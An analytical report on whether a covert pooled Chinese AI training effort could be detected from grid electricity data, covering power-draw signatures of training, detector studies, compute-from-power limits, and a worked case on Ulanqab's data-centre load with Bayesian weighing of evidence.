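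A training site would be easier to find than the miners in some ways. Miners can spread their machines over hundreds of small sites, because each machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection. They can also switch off during an inspection or move to another province. Half a million H100-equivalents on one training run need fast links to each other. Even if the project used several sites, each would be a large building with heavy cooling and a power supply that nobody could move quickly.

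But the miners were hiding from the state, while a pooled training effort would have the state's help. Local officials and grid companies that had been told to find miners would now be told to keep the training site secret. Anyone can also estimate Bitcoin's total worldwide hashrate from its public ledger, and miners have to contact a mining pool to share in its rewards. A training run has no public ledger and doesn't need to contact an outside pool, so the data that exposed Chinese mining would not exist.

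## Telling training from other computing, and one project from many

An analyst who has found a steady load of several hundred megawatts, and has ruled out a smelter, still has to work out whether the computers are training a model, answering users' requests or doing something else, such as keeping a bank's accounts. Power readings taken at very short intervals can help distinguish these uses, but they can't show who directs the work. If a pooled effort took over chips that were already busy, the load might hardly change.

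### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a training run, all the chips compute and then exchange results. They draw less power during the exchange because much of their circuitry is idle. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of tens of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

The cycle often takes about a second. Monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations at about that rate, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Some runs are slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives one to ten seconds per step for H100s, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes swings as slow as one every 20 seconds. The timing depends on the model, the amount of data in each step, the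 chips and the network.

An idle H100 draws about 100 watts, a seventh of its rated power. If 100,000 of them fell to idle during each exchange, the load on the grid would swing by 67 MW, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. The model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* has a smaller drop, about 30 percent. At the 1.1 GW test site, where computing equipment draws about 0.9 GW, that would be 270 MW.

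Power use during inference follows a daily cycle but has no regular pattern from second to second. The serving software continually adds new requests and removes finished ones, so the amount of work in each step varies. Each new request also causes a short burst of power use while the model processes the prompt, and these bursts come at irregular times.

A large inference site also runs many copies of a model independently, so their fluctuations in power use partly cancel. The total for 100 independent copies typically varies by only 10 times as much as one copy, whereas the total for 100 groups of chips moving in lockstep varies by 100 times as much as one group.

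### What averaging does to the rhythm

Most electricity meters average out these swings. A 15-minute reading covers 900 seconds, or about 900 training cycles, and reports only their average. If an instrument averages power over $\tau$ seconds, the fraction of a rhythm with frequency $f$ that survives is:

$$A = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

A one-second average completely removes a rhythm of exactly one cycle a second, because each reading covers one whole rise and fall. The table uses a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second.

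| Averaging period | Share of the swing that survives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| 1 second | 11% |
| 1 minute | less than 1% |
| 15 minutes | less than 0.05% |

The instrument also has to take at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm properly. Of the grid records described earlier, only those from phasor measurement units are fast enough.

### How well a detector works

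In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. In each simulation, one large job had 90 percent of the site's peak computing power, and eight smaller jobs for training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) shared the rest. The detector had to determine from five minutes of power readings whether the large job was a training run or inference.

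The rhythm of a real run drifts, which makes it harder to find. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a tone whose pitch wanders. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

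$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k}\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j,\,j} - \lambda \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency the path passes through in frame $j$, and $L$ measures how far that frequency stands out from the others in the same frame. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the score whenever the path jumps between frequencies. A training run scores highly because its tone lasts and changes frequency slowly. Inference produces only scattered peaks, and jumping between them lowers the path's score.

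The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the inference cases. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 percent when the rhythm was stable, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the detection rate fell to 32 percent.

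A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers also combined the results over a whole day, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run produced a false alarm.

All the power readings behind these results are synthetic, which is their main weakness. The training model rests on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against a real site. Measurements from whole data centres are mostly trade secrets. The 96 percent figure is therefore best read as evidence that the method can work, and the method's accuracy at a Chinese data centre is unknown.

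Other loads with a regular cycle also set off the detector. The researchers found that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, produced a regular cycle of its own when its power controls adjusted to a changing load. Bulk jobs that run a finished model over a large set of documents may repeat much as training does. A site may also be doing smaller training runs that an agreement permits, and the detector can't measure the size of a run.

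The lack of a rhythm in power use doesn't rule out training either. Rapid swings strain electrical equipment, so operators try to smooth them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, 2025) describes tests of several ways to do this on real hardware and in a Microsoft simulator. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing completely removed the training pulses on one large cluster. An operator can also disguise training deliberately, though doing so has drawbacks.

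Even a correct detection of training would be weak evidence of pooling. In the simulations, an alarm was about 96 times as likely with a large training run as with inference, so it would be very good evidence of training. But Alibaba and DeepSeek also train models, and their runs would produce the same kind of rhythm in power use as a state project, so an alarm would be about equally likely in either case.

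A sensor closer to the chips can better distinguish training from other computing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200. He recorded the current during work that an operator might declare, such as inference, and used software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous monitoring test, it caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within about three seconds.

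This was one chip running a small model, and the check depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. If that recording is wrong, the monitor can miss training without giving any warning. Someone also has to enter the building to attach the probe. That would require China's agreement, and this report is about searching without it.

### How much computing took place

Treaty proposals often limit the total number of operations in a training run, so a verifier would want to calculate that number from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this is difficult. They describe a chip's power as:

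$$P = rF + P_0$$

$F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each operation uses, and $P_0$ is the power the machine draws however much it computes. A meter measures only the total power, $P$, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

On an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format and some from the values in the calculation, neither of which can be measured with a meter outside the facility.

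Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computing the machine could do without its energy total looking wrong. They expressed this amount as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period at full speed in its declared number format.

| What the verifier knows | Undeclared computing that power can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Little beyond the power reading, worst case | up to 1.16 times capacity |
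| The same, using a schedule the researchers constructed | at least 0.41 times capacity |
| A great deal more, with the most extra restrictions on the operator | up to 0.059 times capacity |

The first figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. It is also an upper limit that combines several worst cases, which might not all occur together. The true limit without extra restrictions lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

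These fractions could amount to an entire training run. Half a million H100-equivalents could perform at most about $4.3\times10^{27}$ 16-bit operations in 100 days. If the A100 results applied to these chips, even the 0.41 figure would allow $1.8\times10^{27}$ undeclared operations, more than the $1.5\times10^{27}$ in the 100-day run calculated earlier. With the most restrictions, the undeclared total would fall to about $2.5\times10^{26}$. The measurements come from one type of chip and assume a perfect meter, so the numbers would differ at a real site.

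### The dispute over power as a means of verification

Power monitoring is attractive mainly because a large AI site can't run without electricity, and a utility can measure how much it uses from outside the building. The verifier also doesn't have to trust the chips or the operator's software.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes power monitoring among its methods, but they would rely more on tracking chips. Their main objection to power monitoring is that data centres can be small. One with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of these sites could hold 100,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect that distributed training will let them work together on one training run. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, they think a government determined to break an agreement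 could easily afford it.

A site that small could be put in many places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, which probably leaves out many in China. They think outsiders could still find most AI sites of that size if nobody was hiding them, mainly by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images, but that even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if it was deliberately hidden.

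The other objection is that chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the power needed for a given amount of computing halves every 18 months, and a 1.1 GW effort would need about 270 MW after three years. Huawei's chips may improve more slowly, as the estimates for its Horinger campus suggested.

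Chips, by contrast, come from few factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that a verifier would need to watch, and a chip is still recognisable wherever its owner installs it. They also point out that most data centres contain few AI chips, so inspecting every large electricity user would waste effort and might expose sensitive government systems.

This case is weaker for China than for most countries. China makes a growing share of its chips itself, and foreign monitors would need Beijing's permission to count them. Estimates of smuggled chips also vary more than fivefold. Outsiders can't follow chips from a Chinese factory to a data centre without inspection rights, but they may be able to see a new substation and estimate how much power it supplies.

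The objection about small sites also assumes that the state has a strong reason to spread out its chips. A treaty banning large training runs would give it one. Without such a ban, a government in a hurry would probably prefer a few large sites, which are cheaper and easier to run. Huawei chips equivalent to half a million H100s would need about 100 sites of 11 MW if each site held the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. Electricity data would be nearly useless for finding those sites, but much more useful for finding the same chips at four sites of 275 MW.

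### Reassigning chips that are already at work

Both sides of this dispute focus mostly on finding unknown data centres, but a pooled effort might not need any. The government could tell companies to turn over chips already running in well-known buildings, and electricity use might barely change.

Mughees and colleagues describe the power needs of training and inference as comparable. The next table shows how the load would change if operators switched half a million H100-equivalents to a pooled run, assuming the chips draw 1.08 GW at full power and 90 percent of that, or 0.97 GW, during the run.

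| What the chips were doing before | Load before | Change when the run starts |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet installed | 0 | +0.97 GW |
| Switched on but idle | 0.22–0.27 GW | +0.70 to +0.76 GW |
| Serving customers at an average of 70 percent of full power | 0.76 GW | +0.22 GW |
| Training their owners' models at 90 percent | 0.97 GW | 0 |

The idle figures assume that idling equipment draws 20 to 25 percent of full power, as Mughees and colleagues report. The 70 percent figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range for typical AI sites. The load of internet data services grows by about 0.22 GW every three weeks, so an increase of that size would not be noticeable in the monthly figures even if it all occurred in one month.

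Hourly readings might show a change that isn't visible in the totals. A site that serves Chinese users is busier in the daytime than at four in the morning, while a training run continues through the night. If the night-time dip in electricity use disappeared at several sites in the same week, that would be a good reason to investigate. But the cause might be that a company had started using its spare night-time capacity for its own training, or for bulk jobs that customers don't need immediately.

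If the chips were already training commercial models, even the hourly readings might not change when a new run began. The rhythm of the power draw might speed up or slow down if the new run used a different model or batch size. But companies often change models, so a new rhythm would show only that a new job had started.

The displaced work could provide better evidence. Customers who lost their chips would look for others, delay their products or complain. If they found idle chips at other sites, the load would rise there. An analyst who watched only the sites that had joined the project would miss that rise.

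### One run at several sites

A 1.1 GW training run split evenly across four hubs would add 275 MW at each if the chips were new. That is about what internet data services add nationally in a month, but it would nearly double the data-centre load of a city like Zhongwei. Local figures could therefore still reveal the new load, but they wouldn't show that the four increases came from the same run.

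The sites' second-by-second readings might. If all the chips exchange results at every step, the loads at the four sites should rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed a test for this, using the readings that grid operators receive from substations. They write the changing part of each site's load as:

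$$p_i(t) = a_i\,s(t) + \varepsilon_i(t)$$

The signal $s(t)$ comes from the shared training run, $a_i$ measures how strongly site $i$ follows it, and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is everything else happening at that site. The test calculates how much of the variation at all the sites a single shared pattern can explain. If every pair of $N$ sites has the same correlation $\rho$, that share is:

$$S = \frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

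For three unrelated sites, $S$ is 0.33. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.87, and with perfect correlation it is 1.

A simulation tested this on a grid with three AI sites of 200 to 250 MW each, with load measured once a second. The test flagged 52 percent of the time windows in which the sites' loads moved together, but also 20.8 percent of those in which they didn't. Because windows without joint movement were much more common, only about 53 of the 192 flags were correct. The test caught 5 of the 13 separate episodes of joint movement, and several of those it missed were short.

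One reason for the false alarms is that power use at unrelated sites can rise and fall together. The simulation gave all three sites a similar 20-second cooling cycle, which raised the typical value of $S$ in ordinary windows from 0.33 to about 0.52. The researchers also used correlation to decide which windows counted as synchronised, so the test partly compares one measure of correlation with another. Its accuracy on a real training run shared between sites could be better or worse.

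Chaudhary and colleagues treat the exchange of results as a brief rise in power, while most of the other studies describe a drop. Testing whether the sites' loads move together works in either case, but the disagreement suggests that researchers don't yet know exactly what the load of a multi-site run looks like.

Distance may also weaken the shared rhythm, mainly because of the amount of data that sites must exchange. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters produces about 2 terabytes of results to exchange. Sending them once over a link that carries one terabit a second would take 16 seconds. Signal delay is a smaller problem, because light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is short compared with a one-second step.

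Developers can reduce this delay by compressing the data or by letting each site train for longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to make training across many sites practical, although most of the published work is at small scale. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, which exchanged results synchronously over the company's own network. If sites exchange results only occasionally, each site's power use may follow its own pattern most of the time and look like a separate training run.

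At the 98 percent efficiency that Liu Yunjie reported for the Chinese long-distance tests, a 100-day run would take about 102 days. The chips would spend nearly as large a share of their time computing as they would in one building, and the average load at each site would barely fall. If the result holds at large scale, a multi-site run shouldn't look unusually idle.

Faults could be a clearer sign than the rhythm. When part of a tightly synchronised run fails, the other sites soon have to wait. Repeated stops and restarts at the same moments in Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou would be hard to explain as separate commercial work, especially if there were no grid disturbances at those times. An analyst would need precisely timed readings from several grid companies to see this, and none of them publishes such readings.

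### Evidence of who directs the work

Electricity data can't identify the project, so the analyst needs evidence from people, documents and equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten list sales records, building permits, company documents, whistleblowers and intelligence sources among the ways to trace hidden computing. To show a pooled effort, the evidence would have to connect several sites to the same project and show that a state body directs it.

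| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An order or contract that assigns computing time | Who controls the chips, and for how long | Whether the sites all work on one model |
| Budgets and payments | Which agency or company pays | Whether the money is an ordinary subsidy |
| Chip sales and delivery records | Who owns the machines, and whether the types match | Who uses them |
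| Fast private links between sites | That the sites could share a training run | Whether they do |
| Engineers from rival companies on one team | That the companies are cooperating | Which data centres they use |
| Accounts from people inside the project | Potentially all of these | Whether the source is right |

The order or contract matters most because ownership can be misleading. A state company may own a data centre but rent every chip to private customers, while a private company may give all of its data centre's computing time to a government laboratory. Only the second data centre could be part of a pooled effort, and a list of state-owned sites would omit it.

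Ownership records for China also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. It assigns 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million only to China as a whole. An analyst who doesn't know which companies have those chips can't check whether the chips have been handed over.

People may be the best source. A project that took chips from several companies would involve their engineers, managers and disappointed customers, and the larger the project, the more people could talk about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking agreements. But they assume some cooperation from the country concerned, and a Chinese engineer who spoke to foreigners about a secret state project would take a serious personal risk.

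Electricity data could help test a source's claims. Suppose an engineer says that three named data centres stopped serving customers on 3 March and began a joint training run. If hourly readings showed that the night-time dip in electricity use disappeared at all three on that date, the account would be much more believable. If the dip continued for the rest of the month, the engineer would have to explain why.

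## A worked case: Ulanqab in 2026

Ulanqab is a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. Internet data services there used 4 TWh of electricity in the first half of 2026, 85.2 percent more than a year earlier, according to local statistics bureau figures cited by Caixin Global, the English-language arm of a Chinese business news group. Someone looking for a pooled training effort could easily take that figure as evidence of one.

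The half-year had 4,344 hours, so 4 TWh is an average load of about 921 MW. Dividing by 1.852 gives 2.16 TWh for the first half of 2025, or 497 MW. The increase of 424 MW is more than twice what data centres added in a year in Datong or Zhongwei. Caixin's English text is an AI-generated summary of a longer article, so the bureau's own release would be a safer source for the exact figures.

### Is there a large new load?

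Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2025 and should use 9 TWh in 2026. Its electricity use is almost certainly growing, though a second official figure makes the timing of this growth unclear.

| Period | What the figure covers | Consumption | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Internet data services (calculated) | 2.16 TWh | 497 MW |
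| All of 2025 | Computing industry | 4.3 TWh | 491 MW |
| First half of 2026 | Internet data services | 4 TWh | 921 MW |
| All of 2026 | Computing industry (estimate) | 9 TWh | 1,027 MW |

If both series cover the same customers, those customers used 2.14 TWh in the second half of 2025, an average of 485 MW. Their load would then have stayed flat throughout 2025 and almost doubled around New Year, as it would if a 436 MW site had been switched on.

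That is hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in Ulanqab grew from 38 MW of IT power in July 2025 to 221 MW in December, so the city's load should have risen during those months. The national load of internet data services also rose by only about 0.6 GW between October 2025 and the first two months of 2026, and a 436 MW jump in Ulanqab would have been around 70 percent of that.

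More likely, the two series cover different customers. Officials may also have moved some existing customers into the internet data services category, which would raise its growth rate without any new machines. Rounding could matter too. If "4 billion" kilowatt-hours was rounded from a figure between 3.5 and 4.5 billion, the average load was between 806 and 1,036 MW. Monthly figures for the city would show whether the jump was real.

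The VNET campus can explain much of the annual increase. According to Epoch's timeline, none of its buildings was running before July 2025. China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024) gives a PUE below 1.26 for Ulanqab. At a PUE of 1.26, with equipment running at 60 to 100 percent of full draw, the campus would have added 167 to 278 MW. That leaves 146 to 257 MW of the increase for everyone else. Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of the city's data centres, according to Caixin. It could plausibly have added that much by itself, but this is a guess without a figure for its load there.

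Another check is to compare Ulanqab's share of China's AI computing capacity with its share of the electricity used by internet data services. Local authorities put the city's computing capacity at 190,000 petaflops, more than 90 percent of it for AI, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. Li and Yuan's *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (2026) puts national AI capacity at 2.45 million petaflops at the end of July, so Ulanqab has about 7 percent of the country's declared AI capacity. Internet data services nationwide used 49.4 TWh in the first half of the year, according to SMM's *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%* (2026), and Ulanqab used about 8 percent of that.

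A large stock of undeclared chips should push the city's share of electricity well above its share of computing. The two shares are close, which is weak evidence against such a stock. But this check could miss a site of several hundred megawatts, because one percentage point of the national figure is about 114 MW, the dates don't match, and the national series omits more than half of data-centre consumption.

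Estimating data-centre load by subtracting other known users' consumption from the city's total would work badly in Ulanqab. *The most important AI story in the world* (Bertrand, 2026), a commentator's essay, gives figures that imply the city consumes about 83 TWh a year, or 9.5 GW on average. A 5 percent error in estimating the other users' consumption would be around 450 MW, more than the whole increase in data-centre load.

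Computing used 4.3 TWh in 2025, about 5 percent of the city's 83 TWh. Most of the rest presumably goes to heavy industry. Bertrand presents the technology companies' investments as a clue to why such a small place uses nearly 1 percent of China's electricity, but attributing all of that consumption to AI would overestimate the AI load by a factor of about twenty.

There is less public evidence about grid connections. In November 2026, CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* described new transmission towers across the plateau outside the city and data centres under construction that the region's power would soon supply. The report doesn't give the lines' voltage or capacity, and many of the buildings they will serve had not yet opened.

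Some of the supply bypasses the public grid. Centrin Data, a data-centre company, has 300 MW of wind and solar capacity connected to its site by a 16-kilometre private line, according to Global Times. It expects to use 848 GWh of this electricity a year, an average of 97 MW. If the city's statistics leave out electricity from private lines, the true data-centre load is higher than 921 MW.

### How large a training run could the load support?

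The city's 921 MW internet data services load also limits how much computing could be running in Ulanqab. Huawei's 910C needs about 1.8 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*, a Spanish report, gives a PUE below 1.15 for the area. At a PUE between 1.15 and 1.26, 921 MW could power 406,000 to 445,000 H100-equivalents on these chips. A pooled run with 500,000 would have needed more than 921 MW, even with no other customers using power.

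This limit depends on which chips are used and which data centres the statistics cover. Half a million H100-equivalents on Nvidia GB200s would need only about 535 MW at a PUE of 1.26, so they would fit. But that would require most of the chips in Epoch's median smuggling estimate to be in one city. A data centre classified under research or telecommunications would not be counted in the 921 MW.

A smaller pooled effort is harder to rule out. The 146 to 257 MW that the VNET campus doesn't account for could power enough 910Cs to match 64,000 to 113,000 H100s. A quarter of a larger training run could fit within that capacity, with the rest at other hubs.

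### Is it training?

Some of the computing in Ulanqab is probably AI training. According to Epoch AI, VNET has described its campus there as oriented towards large language models and as handling training-related requests. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that AI training in China is moving west for cheap energy, while inference is moving east to be near users. He said that clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had moved to western hubs such as Ulanqab.

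These are general statements by companies that sell data-centre services, and neither includes the share of machines doing training. Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing for inference, with a network delay of about 4 milliseconds. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* notes that some reasoning tasks, as well as training, can tolerate the delay. An analyst therefore can't determine from the city's location whether its data centres are doing training or inference.

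The city's data centres have several other known or planned uses. Apple chose the city for data centres serving its iCloud storage service, according to Xataka. Global Times lists autonomous driving, computer vision and chip design alongside AI training and inference. Under its development plan for 2026 to 2028, the city aims to become a "Token Capital". Tokens are the units of text or other data that AI models process, so selling tokens means selling inference.

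The number of racks is also evidence of a mixture. Global Times reported in late October that Ulanqab had 460,000 server racks in operation. Dividing the 921 MW among them gives about 2 kW per rack, whereas a rack of GB200 chips draws about 145 kW. Most of the racks must therefore hold ordinary servers or be nearly empty, unless officials count notional "standard racks" rather than physical ones.

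If the petaflops are in 16-bit arithmetic and all the declared AI capacity comes from Huawei 910Cs, the chips would draw about 390 MW at full power. Older cloud and storage servers could account for much of the remaining 530 MW. If the chips were H20s instead, the AI capacity alone would need about 1,150 MW. An analyst who wrongly assumed 910Cs could therefore treat the remaining 530 MW as unexplained and infer a hidden training project that doesn't exist.

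The best available answer is that the city hosts AI training on an unknown scale.

### Does it serve one directed project?

The list of tenants suggests many separate businesses. By the end of 2025 Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects with more than 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion) of investment, according to Caixin, and companies including Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek had built there. The table lists the main named projects and how much each could have added to the load in the first half of 2026.

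| Company | What it has or plans | In the load for the first half of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Nearly half of the city's data centres, the first opened in 2020 | Yes |
| VNET | 221 MW of IT power, which Epoch projects will reach 700 MW in late 2027; ByteDance may be the user | Yes |
| Apple, Huawei, Kuaishou, UCloud | Data centres for their own services or for cloud customers | Probably |
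| Centrin Data | A data centre with its own wind and solar supply | Probably, if the statistics include private lines |
| Envision | A campus with 2 GW planned, opened on 6 August 2026 | No, except perhaps for testing |
| DeepSeek | 1 GW planned | No, for this project |
| Z.AI | A gigawatt or more planned in the area | No |
| Chindata and HEC | A gigawatt-scale campus | Probably not |

The named plans add up to at least 5.7 GW, six times the load the city's data centres drew. Some of this may be double counting, because an AI company can rent space on a developer's campus. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports the opening of Envision's campus, which the company says can support a million AI chips. Filling it would take two-thirds of the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it probably opened mostly empty.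 Oladimeji's *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants its site partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

Project counts are just as easy to misread. By late October, Global Times reported 109 signed projects, 22 of them under construction. The Standard reports that a visitor to the main development zone can see just over thirty data centres.

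The data-centre load at Chindata's project could be hard for an analyst to measure. Chindata Group's *Chindata and HEC Deepen Collaboration with AI Compute Projects* (2025) describes a data-centre campus next to factories making electrode foil, a material for electronic components, with renewable power arriving over private lines. An electricity reading for the whole project would include both the factories and the data centres.

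The state is involved. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* reports that Ulanqab is meant to supply Beijing and Tianjin under a plan to centralise computing. Mint's *China’s AI power play* describes the shared national computing pool planned for 2028. Both descriptions fit a network for many customers, and none of the reports on Ulanqab mentions an order or contract letting one project use chips at several companies' sites.

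Alibaba's large share of Ulanqab's data centres could lead to a false alarm. If nearly half of the city's data centres changed their load in the same week, the cause could be Alibaba starting its own training run. An analyst would need to see the change at sites with different operators before considering pooling.

### Weighing the growth with Bayes' rule

The odds formula at the start is one form of Bayes' rule. Another form gives the updated probability directly from three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Every probability below is illustrative, because nobody has measured them for China.

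Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent prior that a pooled effort is using Ulanqab's data centres. Give growth as fast as the city's the same chances as the new gigawatt load in the earlier example, 90 percent with a pooled effort and 80 percent with only commercial expansion. Now imagine 1,000 cities like this one:

- 50 have a pooled effort, and 45 of them show the growth.
- 950 have only commercial data centres, and 760 of them show the growth.

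The growth therefore appears in 805 cities, and 45 of these have a pooled effort. That is 5.6 percent, so the evidence has raised the analyst's estimate by only 0.6 of a percentage point. In symbols, with $H$ for the pooled effort and $E$ for the growth:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}=\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.8\times0.95}\approx0.056$$

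An 80 percent chance of commercial growth this fast seems reasonable for a city with cheap electricity and many commercial tenants. Someone who put that chance at 30 percent would reach an estimate of 14 percent instead, so the dispute should be about how likely such growth is.

Repetition can also distort the estimate. If the analyst treats ten news stories about the same building boom as separate evidence, the 5 percent grows to about 15 percent. The stories rely on the same officials, companies and statistics, so together they deserve little more weight than one.

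### One observation that would matter much more

Suppose Alibaba Cloud, VNET and UCloud all stopped renting Ulanqab capacity to outside customers in the same week, no buyer was named, and hourly readings showed that load at all three no longer dipped at night. A pooled effort might not do this, since it could build new sites or proceed gradually. The chance of seeing this pattern might be 40 percent with a pooled effort and 1 percent without one.

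Of the 1,000 imagined cities, 20 with a pooled effort and 9.5 without one would produce this observation, so the estimated probability of a pooled effort rises from 5 to 68 percent. The observation is less likely than rapid growth with or without pooling, but it is 40 times as likely with pooling as without it.

This result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure. A single company might lease capacity from all three operators without disclosing its name. If the chance of such a deal were 5 percent, the estimate would reach only 30 percent. The analyst also shouldn't count the withdrawn capacity and the missing night-time dip as separate evidence, because one large commercial lease could cause both.

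### If the search finds nothing

An analyst may also conclude that known companies account for all of Ulanqab's load. How much this should lower the estimate depends on whether the search would have found a pooled effort if one existed.

A pooled training effort often wouldn't show up in public statistics. It could take over chips that were already working, or its load could fall within the 146 to 257 MW that the VNET campus leaves unexplained. Suppose the analyst would find no unexplained load 70 percent of the time with a pooled effort and 90 percent of the time without one. In the other 10 percent of cases without one, bad data would produce a false alarm. Finding no unexplained load would then lower the estimated probability of a pooled effort only from 5 to 3.9 percent.

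Complete meter records for every site would make the same finding more informative. If a pooled effort then had only a 20 percent chance of escaping notice, mainly by reusing existing chips, the estimate would fall to 1.2 percent.

| Illustrative observation | Chance if pooled | Chance if commercial | A 5 percent prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth in consumption | 90% | 80% | 5.6% |
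| Rival operators withdraw capacity together | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| The same, if secret leases are more common | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| No unexplained load in public statistics | 70% | 90% | 3.9% |
| No unexplained load in complete meter records | 20% | 90% | 1.2% |

A search of Ulanqab is also weak evidence about the rest of the country. Suppose the 5 percent were the prior for a pooled effort anywhere in China, with a one-in-four chance that such an effort used Ulanqab. Finding nothing in the city's public statistics would then lower the estimate only to about 4.7 percent.

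### A checklist for published claims

1. **Does the number describe power drawn, or something planned?** Adding up announced gigawatts is the easiest way to raise a false alarm. Computing capacity is no substitute either: Xataka, citing a Chinese government research institute, reports that China used only 36.8 percent of its AI computing capacity in 2025.
2. **Which customers does the figure include?** Moving existing customers into a category can look like new load. Leaving out telecoms companies, laboratories or private power lines can make a real load disappear.
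3. **What is the average load in megawatts, and how much can known sites explain?** The comparison needs an error margin, because assuming the wrong chip can create or remove hundreds of megawatts.
4. **Could the load support the claimed training run?** The answer needs a stated chip type and PUE.
5. **What shows that the machines are training a model?** Cheap power, a remote location and an operator's advertising are weak evidence.
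6. **Who controls the computing time?** State ownership, a hub designation or a government-run marketplace often gets mistaken for a single directed project.
7. **How likely would the same evidence be without a pooled effort?** Several articles based on one official figure count as one piece of evidence.
8. **If the claim is that no pooled effort exists, would the search have found one?** False reassurance usually comes from looking only for new sites, or from treating one city's figures as evidence about the whole country.
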